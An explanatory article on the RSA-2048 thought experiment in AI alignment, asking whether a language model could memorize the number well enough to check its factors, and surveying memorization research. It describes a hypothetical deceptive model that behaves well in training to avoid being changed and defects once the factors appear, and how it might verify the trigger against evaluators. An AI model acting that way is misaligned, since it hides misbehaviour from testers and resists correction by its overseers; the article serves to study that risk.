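# Does a language model know the exact RSA-2048 number?

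## What is RSA-2048, and why might a model check factors against it?

RSA-2048 is a number of 617 decimal digits, or 2,048 binary digits (bits), that the computer-security firm RSA Laboratories published as a puzzle. It begins 2519590847 and ends 2120720357. It is the product of two prime numbers, and the puzzle is to find them. As of November 2026, no one has announced a solution. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, use the number in a thought experiment about a model that behaves well until it reads those two primes.

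RSA Laboratories opened its Factoring Challenge in March 1991 to encourage research on how hard large numbers are to factor. The firm had a commercial interest in the answer because its products used RSA, the encryption scheme that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. Anyone who can factor the large number in an RSA key can read the messages that the key protects. The first list of numbers ran from 100 digits to 617 (its last entry, RSA-617, is a different number from RSA-2048). In 2001 the firm added a second list, from 576 bits to 2,048, with prizes from $10,000 to $200,000. RSA-2048 was the longest number on it and carried the top prize. The firm closed the challenge in 2007 and withdrew the unclaimed prizes. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reported that the team that factored the 768-bit number two years later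 was too late to collect its $50,000 prize.

RSA Laboratories said it generated the numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so that no record of the primes would exist. If that is right, nobody can get the factors of RSA-2048 from the people who made it.

Early RSA challenge numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and later ones for their length in bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-260, an example Cook gives in *New RSA number factored*. Engineers also use "RSA-2048" for any 2,048-bit RSA key, but the thought experiment concerns only the challenge number.

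### Easy to multiply, hard to factor

The Internet Society's *Not the Encryption Apocalypse…Yet* uses small numbers to show why factoring is harder than multiplying. Working out 23 × 29 is easy, but finding the two numbers that multiply to 437 (19 and 23) takes a bit of time. The gap grows enormously as the numbers get longer. If the two prime factors of RSA-2048 are about equally long, each has about 309 digits. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes some 95,000 single-digit multiplications, plus many additions, which a computer can do almost instantly. Finding them by trying one prime after another is hopeless, since roughly 2 × 10^305 primes lie below the square root of RSA-2048.

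The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, avoids that search. To factor a number N, it looks for two different numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N. Then N divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y), and with reasonable luck one prime factor of N divides x − y and the other divides x + y. The greatest common divisor of x − y and N is then one of the prime factors, and it is quick to compute. Nearly all the work goes into finding x and y. A long "sieving" stage collects a huge number of partial relations, and a matrix computation combines them.

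For six years, RSA-250 was the largest number from the challenge to be factored with this method. According to the announcement that Schneier (2020) reproduced in *RSA-250 Factored*, the computation ran on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. It took roughly 2,700 core-years (years of work for a single processor core), including 2,450 for sieving. Three more numbers were then factored within ten weeks.

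| Number | Digits | Bits | Date of factorization | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 28 February 2020 | Boudot, Gaudry, Guillevic, Heninger, Thomé, Zimmermann |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | Eric Lu |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | Stephen Weis |
| RSA-270 | 270 | 895 | 12 November 2026 | Eric Lu |
| RSA-2048 | 617 | 2,048 | none | nobody |

Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, announced the first of the 2026 results by posting 130 digits on X with the words "divides RSA-260". He gave no method at the time, apart from what was probably a joke about paper and pencil. He cannot have sampled primes at random and tried each one, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* guessed, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length. Anyone can confirm the result with one division, without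 knowing his method. Gudipati's (2026) entry in an online catalogue of primes, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, gives the other factor. Weis likewise posted a factor of RSA-896 for anyone to check. RSA-896 is still the largest of the four numbers, one bit longer than RSA-270.

How far is this from RSA-2048? A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of the number field sieve in proportion to

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

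The rule estimates that factoring RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much computation as factoring RSA-250. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American to expect roughly three times as much, so the rule works well enough over a short distance. For RSA-2048, the rule gives about 2.3 × 10^11 times as much computation as RSA-250, or some 600 trillion core-years. The rule leaves out smaller terms, so the leading digit is unreliable, but even if the estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, the records of 2026 bring RSA-2048 no closer in any practical sense.

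A quantum computer could bring the factoring of RSA-2048 closer. Shor's algorithm, a factoring method for such machines, scales far better than the sieve, but how large a machine it needs is still an open question. A group in Sydney has estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits (the basic components of a quantum computer) would be enough to factor a 2,048-bit number, about a tenth of the previous estimate. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called the claim entirely plausible but stressed that he had not verified the details. Today's machines are much too small. It is reasonable to think both that no one can factor RSA-2048 now and that someone eventually will, and the thought experiment relies on both beliefs.

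### A trigger that no tester can pull

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights step by step until the model is good at predicting a huge body of text, called the training data. They then usually train the model further by rewarding answers they want and penalizing answers they don't.

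All this shapes how the model behaves on the inputs it gets during training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings where no single action is catastrophic, so good average behaviour is enough, from settings where one bad action could be a catastrophe. Researchers have proposed adversarial training for the second kind. An adversary, either a person or another model, searches for inputs on which the model does something unacceptable. The developers penalize the model for that behaviour, and the search starts again. If the adversary eventually stops finding such inputs, the developers hope that none remain.

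Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has written about why that hope may fail. One reason is the time it takes to find failures. In his example, the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so the 25th takes about a year and the 30th takes 34 years. Failures that the adversary never reached will then keep appearing in the real world.

His RSA-2048 example makes a sharper point. Imagine a model that works as follows:

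- It picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048.
- If a solution to the puzzle appears in its input, it behaves badly.
- Otherwise it behaves well.

An adversary who could read the model's inner workings as easily as a page of code, and see the line where the bad behaviour starts, would know that the trigger is an input containing two large numbers whose product is RSA-2048. But the adversary could not write such an input without knowing the two numbers. Once somebody publishes the factors, they will turn up in news stories and users' questions, and so will appear in the model's inputs during ordinary use.

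Christiano called the example simple but silly, and people use it as a limiting case, not as a forecast of what models will do. Evan Hubinger, who developed Christiano's approach further while at OpenAI, applied it to deceptive models, which have other goals but act as their developers wish during training so that training won't change them. Such a model would have reason to look for evidence that training is over. Hubinger describes this evidence as a condition on the input that is easier to check than to bring about. The factors of RSA-2048 fit this description about as well as anything could. A date in the text, say 2030, is much weaker evidence, since a tester can type a false date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, is in one respect worse for the tester than the factors, because there may be no proof to find, whereas RSA-2048 is known to have factors,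 so an input that would trigger the model certainly exists.

For comparison, Hubinger also calculates the risk from a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose the model has behaved acceptably on n test inputs and will handle m inputs in use. Assuming a uniform prior over its failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in use is m/(m + n + 1). With a million clean tests and a thousand uses, that is about 0.1 per cent, and more testing lowers it further. The calculation assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 violates this assumption, because the trigger has practically no chance of appearing in testing, however large n is.

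A tester with access to the weights but not the factors might still find the part of the model that performs the check and force it to succeed. That could work if the check sits in one recognizable place, but a model might implement it in a scrambled form, and deciding whether two scrambled computations do the same thing generally takes a great deal of computation. Another option, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger later formalized, is to let the adversary supply a description of the dangerous input (a "pseudo-input") instead of the input itself. Testers could also wait until someone publishes the factors, then run the missing test at once. This would catch a model that misbehaves crudely and immediately. It helps less if the model is already running in many places, or if it has by then taken steps whose harm appears only later.

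### The number on the other side of the comparison

All of these replies grant that the model's check works. It is worth looking at what the check consists of.

Anyone can type two long numbers and claim that they are the factors of RSA-2048. If the model in the thought experiment accepted such a claim without checking, it would be triggered the first time an evaluator (whoever tests or trains the model and chooses what it is shown) gave it false factors. The model therefore has to multiply the two 309-digit numbers and compare the product with RSA-2048 itself, which is called the modulus. The thought experiment assumes that the model has the correct modulus.

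To check claimed factors of RSA-2048, a model needs the modulus to compare their product with. The text that presents the factors may well quote the modulus, but in a test the evaluator writes that text and can put any number there. A model with web access could look the modulus up, but an evaluator who runs the test environment can decide what the search returns. The only copy that the evaluator doesn't supply during the test is one already stored in the model's weights.

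Christiano has argued that training can make a part of a model intelligent only by exercising it, so a model that fails in a competent, purposeful way must in some sense already be testing for the relevant conditions during training. If he is right, a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 would also need its copy of the modulus while developers are still working on it, and could not first acquire the number once it is in use.

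A programmer writing such a trigger by hand could paste in the whole number, which fits in 256 bytes. A language model instead learns whatever it knows of RSA-2048 from web pages and documents in its training data, where the number appears as a long run of digits with no pattern to help. The model also doesn't read those digits as a single quantity. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, which often cover one to three digits of a long number. At three digits each, RSA-2048 takes 206 tokens.

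Different errors in the model's copy of RSA-2048 could have very different effects. Suppose that a few digits are wrong and that the model compares the whole number. When the true factors appear, the model multiplies them correctly, finds that the product doesn't match its copy, and rejects them, which is a false rejection. The bad behaviour never occurs, because only the factors of the incorrect number could now trigger it, and nobody has any reason to publish those.

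Or suppose the model doesn't know the number well enough to detect a substitute. An evaluator can choose two large primes, multiply them, and present the product (a look-alike modulus) as RSA-2048, along with its factors. If the model takes these factors for the real ones, it has made a false acceptance, and it misbehaves in front of the evaluators it was supposed to fool.

The trigger fails if the model accepts false factors or rejects the real ones, but an evaluator can detect only the first error until the real factors are public. Before then, a model that would reject the real factors and one that would recognize them can behave identically in every test.

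## How much of the number must a model know to check a factorization?

To check a factorization, a model needs RSA-2048 only to compare it with the product of the factors, so how much of the number it must remember depends on what else it can read. The text may give only the factors, or it may also include a long number labeled RSA-2048. The model may also be able to look the number up with a tool such as web search.

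### Factors alone, a quoted number, or a search result

When Eric Lu announced a factor of RSA-260, the post that Scientific American described didn't include RSA-260 itself, so a reader who wanted to check the claim had to find the number elsewhere. A model without tools that read a similar post about RSA-2048 would have to recall all 617 digits of the number and divide it by the factor.

If the model's copy of RSA-2048 has several wrong digits scattered along its length, dividing it by a true factor generally leaves a remainder that looks as arbitrary as the remainder from a false one. The model could try to repair its copy by changing digits and dividing again. This would take about 5,500 attempts for a single wrong digit (617 positions with nine alternatives each) and about 15 million for two.

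Checking is easier when a text gives both factors, because the model can multiply them and then only has to judge whether the 617-digit product is RSA-2048. It could recite RSA-2048 and compare the two numbers, which requires recall, or it could judge whether the product is familiar, which requires only recognition. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested these abilities separately on examples that models had seen only a few times in training. The recognition experiments measured whether a model could distinguish such an example from a new one, and the recall experiments measured whether it could reproduce the example correctly.

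When the text also quotes a number, the model has two things to check. It can check that the factors multiply to the quoted number without remembering RSA-2048, but a writer could pass this check by choosing any factors and multiplying them to make a look-alike modulus. The model must therefore also check that the quoted number is the real RSA-2048, which it can do only from memory.

In ordinary use, a model with a search tool can get all the digits right without remembering any of them. In a test, though, consulting three websites instead of one doesn't help if the evaluator wrote all three. A rough memory is more useful with a search result than alone, because the model can compare the two and, if they are close enough, use the search result for the exact comparison with the product of the claimed factors. A few wrong digits in memory then needn't cause a false rejection.

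### Every digit must match

The strictest way for the model to use its memory is to multiply the claimed factors and accept them only if the product equals the remembered number in every digit. If the memory is exact, this check is as strong as the thought experiment needs. RSA-2048 has only one pair of prime factors, so an evaluator who wants to pass must find them. (The check does have to exclude 1 and RSA-2048 itself, which also multiply to the right number.)

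The strict check fails if the model misremembers even one digit. If the model recalls each digit correctly with probability a, and errors at different positions are independent, it recalls the whole number correctly with probability a^617.

| Accuracy per digit | Expected wrong digits | Chance of a perfect recitation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | about 6 in 10^29 |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 54% |
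| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

A model that recalls each digit with 99 per cent accuracy would almost always reject the true factors. It needs about 99.89 per cent accuracy to have a one-in-two chance of reciting the number perfectly. The strict check would also fail if a news story had a single typing error in the factors, because their product would be wrong.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that errors in different digits are independent, which is doubtful for a language model. If the model writes the number in three-digit tokens, it chooses three digits at once and can get all three wrong together. If we treat the 206 tokens as the independent units instead, 99 per cent accuracy per token gives a perfect recitation about 13 per cent of the time, which is about sixty times the figure for 99 per cent accuracy per digit.

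Errors can also depend on one another over longer distances. Each token depends on the ones the model has already written, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong. A model that recites RSA-2048 perfectly in 99 of 100 attempts, and produces unrelated digits throughout the other, has an average accuracy per digit of about 99.1 per cent. From that accuracy, the formula would predict a perfect recitation less than once in 200 attempts. Average accuracy per digit is therefore a bad guide to whether a model can pass the strict check, unless one also knows how the errors are distributed.

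Developers can run a model so that it always writes the most probable next token. It then gives the same recitation every time the prompt is the same, and that recitation is either perfect or not. For such a model, the 0.2 per cent in the table would describe an outsider's uncertainty about whether the recitation is perfect, not how often the model succeeds.

If the model instead picks its tokens partly at random, it can recite the number several times and take a majority vote at each position. With 99 per cent accuracy and independent errors, three recitations raise the chance of a perfect result from 0.2 per cent to about 83 per cent. Voting does not correct a digit that the model has learned wrongly, because the same wrong digit will tend to recur in each recitation. This might well happen if the training data contained a faulty copy of the number.

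So the strict check requires a lot of memorization, but not clearly more than a language model can manage. Language models have reproduced some long digit strings exactly. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (AIhub, 2021) lists the first 800 digits of pi among the texts that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced from memory.

### Is exact recall really necessary?

A model with imperfect recall can still check a factorization if it only has to tell the true product from an unrelated number. It can count the positions at which the product agrees with its copy of RSA-2048, and accept the factors if the count is high enough.

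The model with 90 per cent accuracy per digit will practically never recite the number perfectly, but it can still recognise the true product. That product agrees with the model's copy in about 555 of 617 places. An unrelated number agrees in about 62, because two unrelated digits match one time in ten. Under the same assumption of independence, each count has a standard deviation of about 7, which is tiny compared with the gap between them. If the model accepts any product that agrees in at least 300 places, an unrelated number passes with a probability below 10^-128, and the chance of rejecting the true product is also negligible.

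Even much worse recall would be enough. At 30 per cent accuracy, the true product would match the model's digits in about 185 places. With a threshold of 120 matches, an unrelated number would pass less than once in ten billion tries, and the true product would fail less than once in ten million. A model that gets seven digits in ten wrong could hardly be said to know RSA-2048, but it could still distinguish the true product from unrelated numbers.

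This tolerant check can still work when the errors are clustered. A model that recites 400 digits correctly and then writes nonsense agrees with the true product in about 422 places, counting chance matches at the end, and passes easily. If the errors start after 200 digits, it agrees in about 242 places. A threshold of 300 would then reject the true factors, even though 242 matches are far more than chance could explain. The right threshold depends on how accurately the model remembers the number, which the model may not know.

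A dropped digit is a more serious problem. If the model skips only the fiftieth digit, every later digit shifts one place to the left. Compared position by position, its copy matches the true product in the first 49 places and in about a tenth of the rest, about 106 in all. A model that knows 616 of the 617 digits would therefore score worse than one that gets 70% of the digits wrong but skips none.

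Aligning the strings before counting fixes this. A standard method finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, which here is a single insertion. For two strings of 617 digits, the usual procedure fills in a table of about 380,000 entries. A short computer program does this instantly, but writing out each entry as text would be very laborious for a model. The method also has to count gaps as errors, because otherwise even two unrelated strings can line up in roughly half of their digits.

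An easier approach is to look for shared runs of digits. Only about one in 27,000 pairs of unrelated 617-digit numbers has a ten-digit run in common, even if the run can start at a different position in each number. A model that found several such runs, in the right order, could be confident that it was looking at RSA-2048 even if its memory of the number had gaps.

The tolerant check is weaker when someone chooses the number deliberately. Passing the strict check requires the factors of RSA-2048, whereas the tolerant check accepts any two primes whose product resembles RSA-2048 closely enough, and those are much easier to find. An evaluator can build a look-alike that shares far more than 62 digits with the real number, so a threshold that easily guards against chance matches may be too low to guard against deliberate ones. A model therefore doesn't need exact recall to tell RSA-2048 from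 a random number, but the protection that the difficulty of factoring gives in the thought experiment depends on how exact the comparison is.

### Remembering something shorter

The model may not need even an imperfect copy of the number. It could remember a short fact about RSA-2048 and check whether the product of the proposed factors fits. The table compares several such facts with full recall. Its middle column gives the rough chance that the modulus of a randomly generated 2,048-bit RSA key would pass, assuming the model remembers the fact correctly.

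| What the model remembers | Chance that a random modulus passes | What someone who chooses the number must do |
|---|---|---|
| Length: 617 digits | certain | nothing special |
| Digit sum: 2,738 | 1 in 140 | try a few hundred products |
| First five and last five digits | 1 in 600 million | choose the second prime to fit |
| SHA-256 hash | 1 in 10^77 | no practical method known |
| All 617 digits | practically zero | factor RSA-2048 |

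A model that knows only the length of RSA-2048 can rule out numbers of a different length, but it can't identify RSA-2048, because RSA-617 and the modulus of every 2,048-bit RSA key are exactly as long. Length would have been enough to identify most of the original challenge numbers, since RSA Laboratories first spaced them ten digits apart, according to the online encyclopedia MathWorld (2005).

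The digits at the two ends are a much better label, and people already use them as one. Barton (2026) titles an online catalogue entry for RSA-2048 *25195...20357 (617-digits)*, which gives only ten digits and the length. Because some texts abbreviate the number this way, a model is also more likely to have been trained on its ends than on its middle. But the ends are easy to forge. The last five digits of a product depend only on the last five digits of its two factors, and its first few digits depend almost entirely on the first few digits of the factors. An evaluator can therefore pick one prime freely and look for a second that gives a product with the right digits at both ends.

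RSA Laboratories published digit sums for its second list. *RSA Challenge n* (Stein, 2001), a page of lecture notes, reproduces the entry for RSA-576, which gives the number's name, prize, length and digit sum, 785. The entry for RSA-2048 presumably included a digit sum too. The 617 digits of RSA-2048 add up to 2,738.

A digit sum can catch copying errors, since changing any single digit changes the sum. A model could use it to test its own recitation, though the check would miss two swapped digits or a lost zero. The sum is a weak substitute for the number itself. Random 617-digit strings have an average digit sum of about 2,777, with a standard deviation of about 71, and roughly one in 200 has the same sum as RSA-2048, 2,738. For products of two large primes, the rate is closer to one in 140, because their digit sums can't be multiples of 3 (the product would then be divisible by 3). An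 evaluator with a computer could easily generate products until one had the right sum.

A cryptographic hash is the only short substitute in the table that also protects against an evaluator trying to pass off a different number. A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length output, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of the input changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a different input with the same hash. A model that remembered the hash of RSA-2048 could multiply the factors, hash the product and compare 64 characters instead of 617 digits. At 99 per cent accuracy per character, and again assuming independent errors, it would recall the whole hash correctly about 53 per cent of the time.

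The model wouldn't have to remember the hash perfectly. If it recalled each character with 90 per cent accuracy, its copy would match the hash of the true product in about 58 of 64 places, and the hash of any other number in about four. If the model required 40 matches, an evaluator would have to generate more than 10^31 look-alikes before one was likely to pass. Allowing for errors is much safer with the hash than with the digits, because an evaluator can choose a product that resembles RSA-2048 but can't steer its hash towards a chosen value.

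But the model has to compute the hash. Written as decimal text, RSA-2048 fills ten blocks of SHA-256 input, and each block goes through 64 rounds of bit operations, so the model would have to carry out 640 rounds without error. A model that can multiply two 309-digit numbers may still be unable to do this. It could use a code tool, but in a test the evaluator may control that tool too, and could make it return the hash of the real RSA-2048 for any input. The hash also depends on the number's exact encoding, so adding a line break at the end or using binary instead of decimal gives a completely different result.

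A model can hardly memorize a hash that its training data doesn't contain. The entry that Stein copied has a digit sum but no hash. If the entry for RSA-2048 followed the same format, RSA Laboratories published only the full 617 digits and a digit sum, which is easy to forge.

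## Do language models memorize long strings of digits exactly?

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got GPT-2 to write the first 824 digits of pi without a mistake, more than the 617 digits that the strict check needs. The version they used had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards.

### The digits of pi

How far GPT-2 got depended heavily on the prompt, the text that it had to continue.

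| Prompt | Method of choosing the continuation | Correct digits of pi |
|---|---|---|
| "3.14159" | greedy decoding | 25 |
| "3.14159" | search over several continuations | 500 |
| "pi is 3.14159" | greedy decoding | 799 |
| "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159" | greedy decoding | 824 |

In greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several continuations at once and drops the least probable ones as it goes, so one bad choice early on doesn't necessarily make the rest wrong.

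GPT-2 had the same weights in all four runs, so it had stored at least 824 digits even when it wrote only 25. One guess is that it stopped early because many pages print only a couple of dozen digits of pi, which would make the number likely to end at about that point. The words "pi is" may make a longer printout more likely.

The same thing could happen with RSA-2048. A message that presents two long factors may be a poor prompt for reciting their product. But a model that reasons in writing can prompt itself, for example by writing "RSA-2048 =" and the first few digits, and then continue the number.

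Pi is an easy case, though. It appears in textbooks, program code, jokes and pages that print thousands of its digits. These copies all begin at the same place but stop at different lengths, so a model is trained on the early digits far more often than the later ones. GPT-2's success with pi therefore doesn't show how many copies of a much more obscure number a model would need to memorize it.

GPT-2's recall of 824 digits of pi shows that neither the length of RSA-2048 nor its lack of pattern rules out exact recall. Pi can be calculated, but GPT-2 is unlikely to have been calculating it while writing. The digits are effectively random to a language model, and 824 random digits contain about 2,740 bits of information, more than the 2,048 bits in RSA-2048.

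### How researchers measure memorization

Carlini and colleagues call a string s "extractable" if there is some prefix c after which s is the model's most probable continuation of that length:

s = arg max f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ as long as s,

where f(s′ | c) is the probability that the model gives to s′ after c. Nobody can check this literally for a long string, because there are 10^617 strings of 617 digits alone. Researchers use greedy decoding or a search as a stand-in. The definition also has a loophole, since a prompt that contains the string and asks the model to repeat it would count. Carlini and colleagues avoided this by using only short prompts.

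A typical test gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data, decodes greedily and compares the output with the real continuation. The required match is usually short compared with RSA-2048. In one analysis in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) counted a passage as memorized if the model got the next 32 tokens right. At three digits per token, that is 96 digits, less than a sixth of the number's length.

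Greedy decoding can also overstate or understate how well a model has memorized a number. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 90 per cent at each of the 206 steps of RSA-2048. Greedy decoding then recites the number perfectly every time. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it recites the number perfectly only about four times in ten billion (0.9^206).

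Now suppose that 205 of the tokens are certain, and at the remaining step the right token has a probability of 40 per cent and a wrong one 50 per cent. Greedy decoding always fails, but random sampling succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts.

A more informative measure is the probability p that a single random sample reproduces the string. The chance of at least one exact copy in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 per cent, the string has a more than 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 samples. The researcher can pick out the correct sample because they already have the string. Similarly, a model that has multiplied two claimed factors could compare the product with thousands of its own recitations, if it had time to write them.

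Another measure doesn't need a recitation at all. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization, describe a test in which researchers add a sentence such as "The random number is r" to the training data, with r drawn from a known set. After training, they rank every possible value of r by how probable the model finds the sentence. The measure, called exposure, is roughly the number of bits of guessing that this ranking saves:

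exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value).

If the true number ranks first among a billion candidates, its exposure is about 30 bits. Exposure is different from the exposure count, which is the number of copies in the training data. Ranking all 617-digit numbers this way would be impossible in practice.

A string planted in this way is called a canary. BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions for language models, includes a random identifier as a canary, which should appear nowhere else. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a model that assigns the identifier an abnormal probability has probably had BIG-bench in its training data. This is a weaker test than reproducing the identifier. Even a perfect reproduction would prove little about RSA-2048, because identifiers of this type hold at most 128 bits, equivalent to about 39 decimal digits.

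### Repetition, model size and context

Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced 21 random sequences, each with at least 50 bits of information. One was a 128-bit identifier that occurred in a single training document. The longest random string they list has 87 characters and occurs only ten times, all in one document. If each character could be any of 64 symbols, the string contains up to 522 bits, the same amount of information as about 157 decimal digits.

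There are two reasons not to expect a model to memorize RSA-2048 from as few as ten copies. GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times, so it processed the ten copies of the string it memorized about 120 times. Carlini and colleagues also found that string by searching GPT-2's output for memorized text, a method that can't find strings the model failed to memorize. There may be many of those that also had ten copies.

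Carlini and colleagues also ran an experiment that recorded failures. One training document contained a long list of links to Reddit discussions, some of them repeated many times. Each link has a random six-character code followed by the discussion's title. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the beginning that all the links share, generated 10,000 continuations from each model and looked for exact matches. If that failed, they supplied the six-character code as a hint and used a search. The table shows the results for the ten links they list that occurred at least 33 times.

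| Parameters | Links reproduced without the hint | Total after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 345 million | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 117 million | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

None of the models reproduced the three listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest model reproduced only one link, which had 359 copies, and it needed the hint to do so.

Thirty-three copies of RSA-2048 would not necessarily be enough for a model of GPT-2's size to memorize it. With 12 passes through the data, 33 copies amount to about 400 exposures. The links are also much easier to learn, because each consists of a six-character code made from 36 letters and digits, which contains 31 bits, followed by a title in ordinary English. RSA-2048 has 66 times as much unpredictable content as the code.

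A model may also fail to reproduce text that it has memorized. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorized samples by prompting GPT-2 with five to ten tokens of web text. The model reliably reproduced none of them when given the same short prompt again, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that had come before the memorized part. Later work on another model family, which Hartmann and colleagues summarize, also found that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when the text occurs more often and when the prompt is longer.

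### Strings that don't resemble ordinary text

Text that occurs often in existing training data differs in many other ways from text that occurs once, so it is hard to tell from counting copies whether repetition itself causes memorization. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by inserting text themselves. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, is public. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model, one on the original data and the other on the same data with some new passages added.

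The new passages were 100 texts of 256 tokens each, from sources published after the Pile was compiled. Huang and colleagues also made a version of each text with its tokens in random order. These shuffled texts are the closest thing in the experiment to a long number, because the model can't use grammar or meaning to predict the next token.

To measure how much a model memorizes from seeing a passage once, researchers put a passage into the first batch of training and continued training for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the passage and recorded the longest run of tokens that it continued correctly. Averaged over 16 passages, the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, at its best continued ordinary text for about 12 tokens and shuffled text for about 5. At three digits per token, 5 tokens would be 15 digits of RSA-2048.

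Even 12 tokens is probably more than a model would memorize in ordinary training. The model in this experiment processed 128 passages per step, while Pythia's original training used 1,024, and the memorized runs got shorter as the number of passages per step increased. Huang and colleagues also roughly doubled the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) to make memorization more likely.

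They then trained a model with 160 million parameters on the passages 40 times and one with 2.8 billion parameters 20 times, starting from three points in the original training. The larger model memorized longer runs despite half as many repetitions. Models further along in training also memorized more of both ordinary and shuffled text. The models memorized more ordinary text than shuffled text in every comparison except one, the larger model at the middle starting point. When the passages appeared five times as often during training, the gap narrowed, especially in the smaller model.

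A string without a pattern is harder to memorize, but a model can still learn it through repetition. Huang and colleagues generated only 64 tokens at a time, or at most 192 digits at three digits per token, so their results don't show how much repetition 617 digits would take.

Digits might be easier to memorize than shuffled words because, in the middle of a long number, a three-digit token has only 1,000 possible values, while a token in shuffled text could be almost any of the tens of thousands in the model's vocabulary. But the same 1,000 tokens also appear in countless other numbers, which could make digits harder. Huang and colleagues studied which parts of a prompt trigger a memorized continuation and found that recalling text without clear structure depends more on relatively rare tokens. A long number contains hardly any rare tokens, so a model might more easily lose track of its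 position in the number.

### Book passages and phone numbers

Language models can also reproduce long stretches of books. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used random snippets from books as prompts and got long sequences of the original text back. Such a passage may well be longer than RSA-2048, but it is weaker evidence about digits than its length suggests, because a model doesn't have to store every word.

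In one test, Huang and colleagues looked at about 2,000 tokens from passages that a model had memorized. A control model that had never seen the passages got about a quarter of those tokens right. For the random digits of RSA-2048, it would get about one digit in ten right.

They found something similar when they looked for text that a model had memorized from a single copy. Of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized from the Pile, 94 per cent occurred at least once in every five million training examples. That rate is roughly 20 copies in the version of the Pile they used, which has about 98 million examples. The median memorized passage had around 900 copies for this model and around 3,900 for the one with 160 million parameters.

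Huang and colleagues examined the remaining 6 per cent by hand. About half were templates, such as repetitive program code, in which the prompt already supplied the parts that vary. Others were variants of common texts with different spacing or punctuation, sequences like numbered lists, or combinations of familiar phrases. In many cases, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could already write it, or something very close. RSA-2048 might have uncounted copies with different spacing, but the other explanations couldn't apply to it.

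A better comparison might be phone numbers, which are short but hard to guess. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 pieces of personal information from the Pile. They gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each piece and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the information exactly. The table gives the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with counts in brackets calculated from the published percentages.

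| Kind of string | Reproduced exactly | Estimated number in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 19.6% (42 of 214) | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 14.2% (18 of 127) | 4.4 million |
| US phone numbers | 3.3% (2 of 61) | 278,000 |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 4.9% (4 of 81) | 29,000 |

An IP address is the numerical address of a device on the internet. Most IP addresses in web text consist only of digits and full stops, yet the model reproduced them several times as often as phone numbers, so difficulty with digits can't be the only reason for the low rate for phone numbers. Phone numbers are much rarer in the Pile as a class. The study also didn't control for how many copies of each string there were, and a well-known IP address may appear on thousands of pages while a private phone number may appear on one.

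The rate for phone numbers is also very uncertain, because it rests on only two successes in 61. Still, the study suggests that exact recall of an ordinary phone number is unusual even with the original context as a prompt. The model's accuracy on IP addresses fell from each of the four groups of digits to the next. If the same pattern held for RSA-2048, a model would know the beginning of the number better than the end. These results are limited evidence about a famous 617-digit number with many copies, because repetition could make up for its length.

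### There is plenty of room

A model might not have enough space to store the number. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information small language models can hold. They trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities (the match with RSA-2048 is a coincidence). Each token contains 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

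For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the amount memorized is

N · S · log₂ V − (bits still needed to write down the data with the model's help).

The second term comes from the probabilities the model gives the data. If the model predicts every token with certainty, no further bits are needed and it has memorized everything. As Morris and colleagues used more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

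At that rate, RSA-2048 takes up the capacity of

2,048 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 570 parameters.

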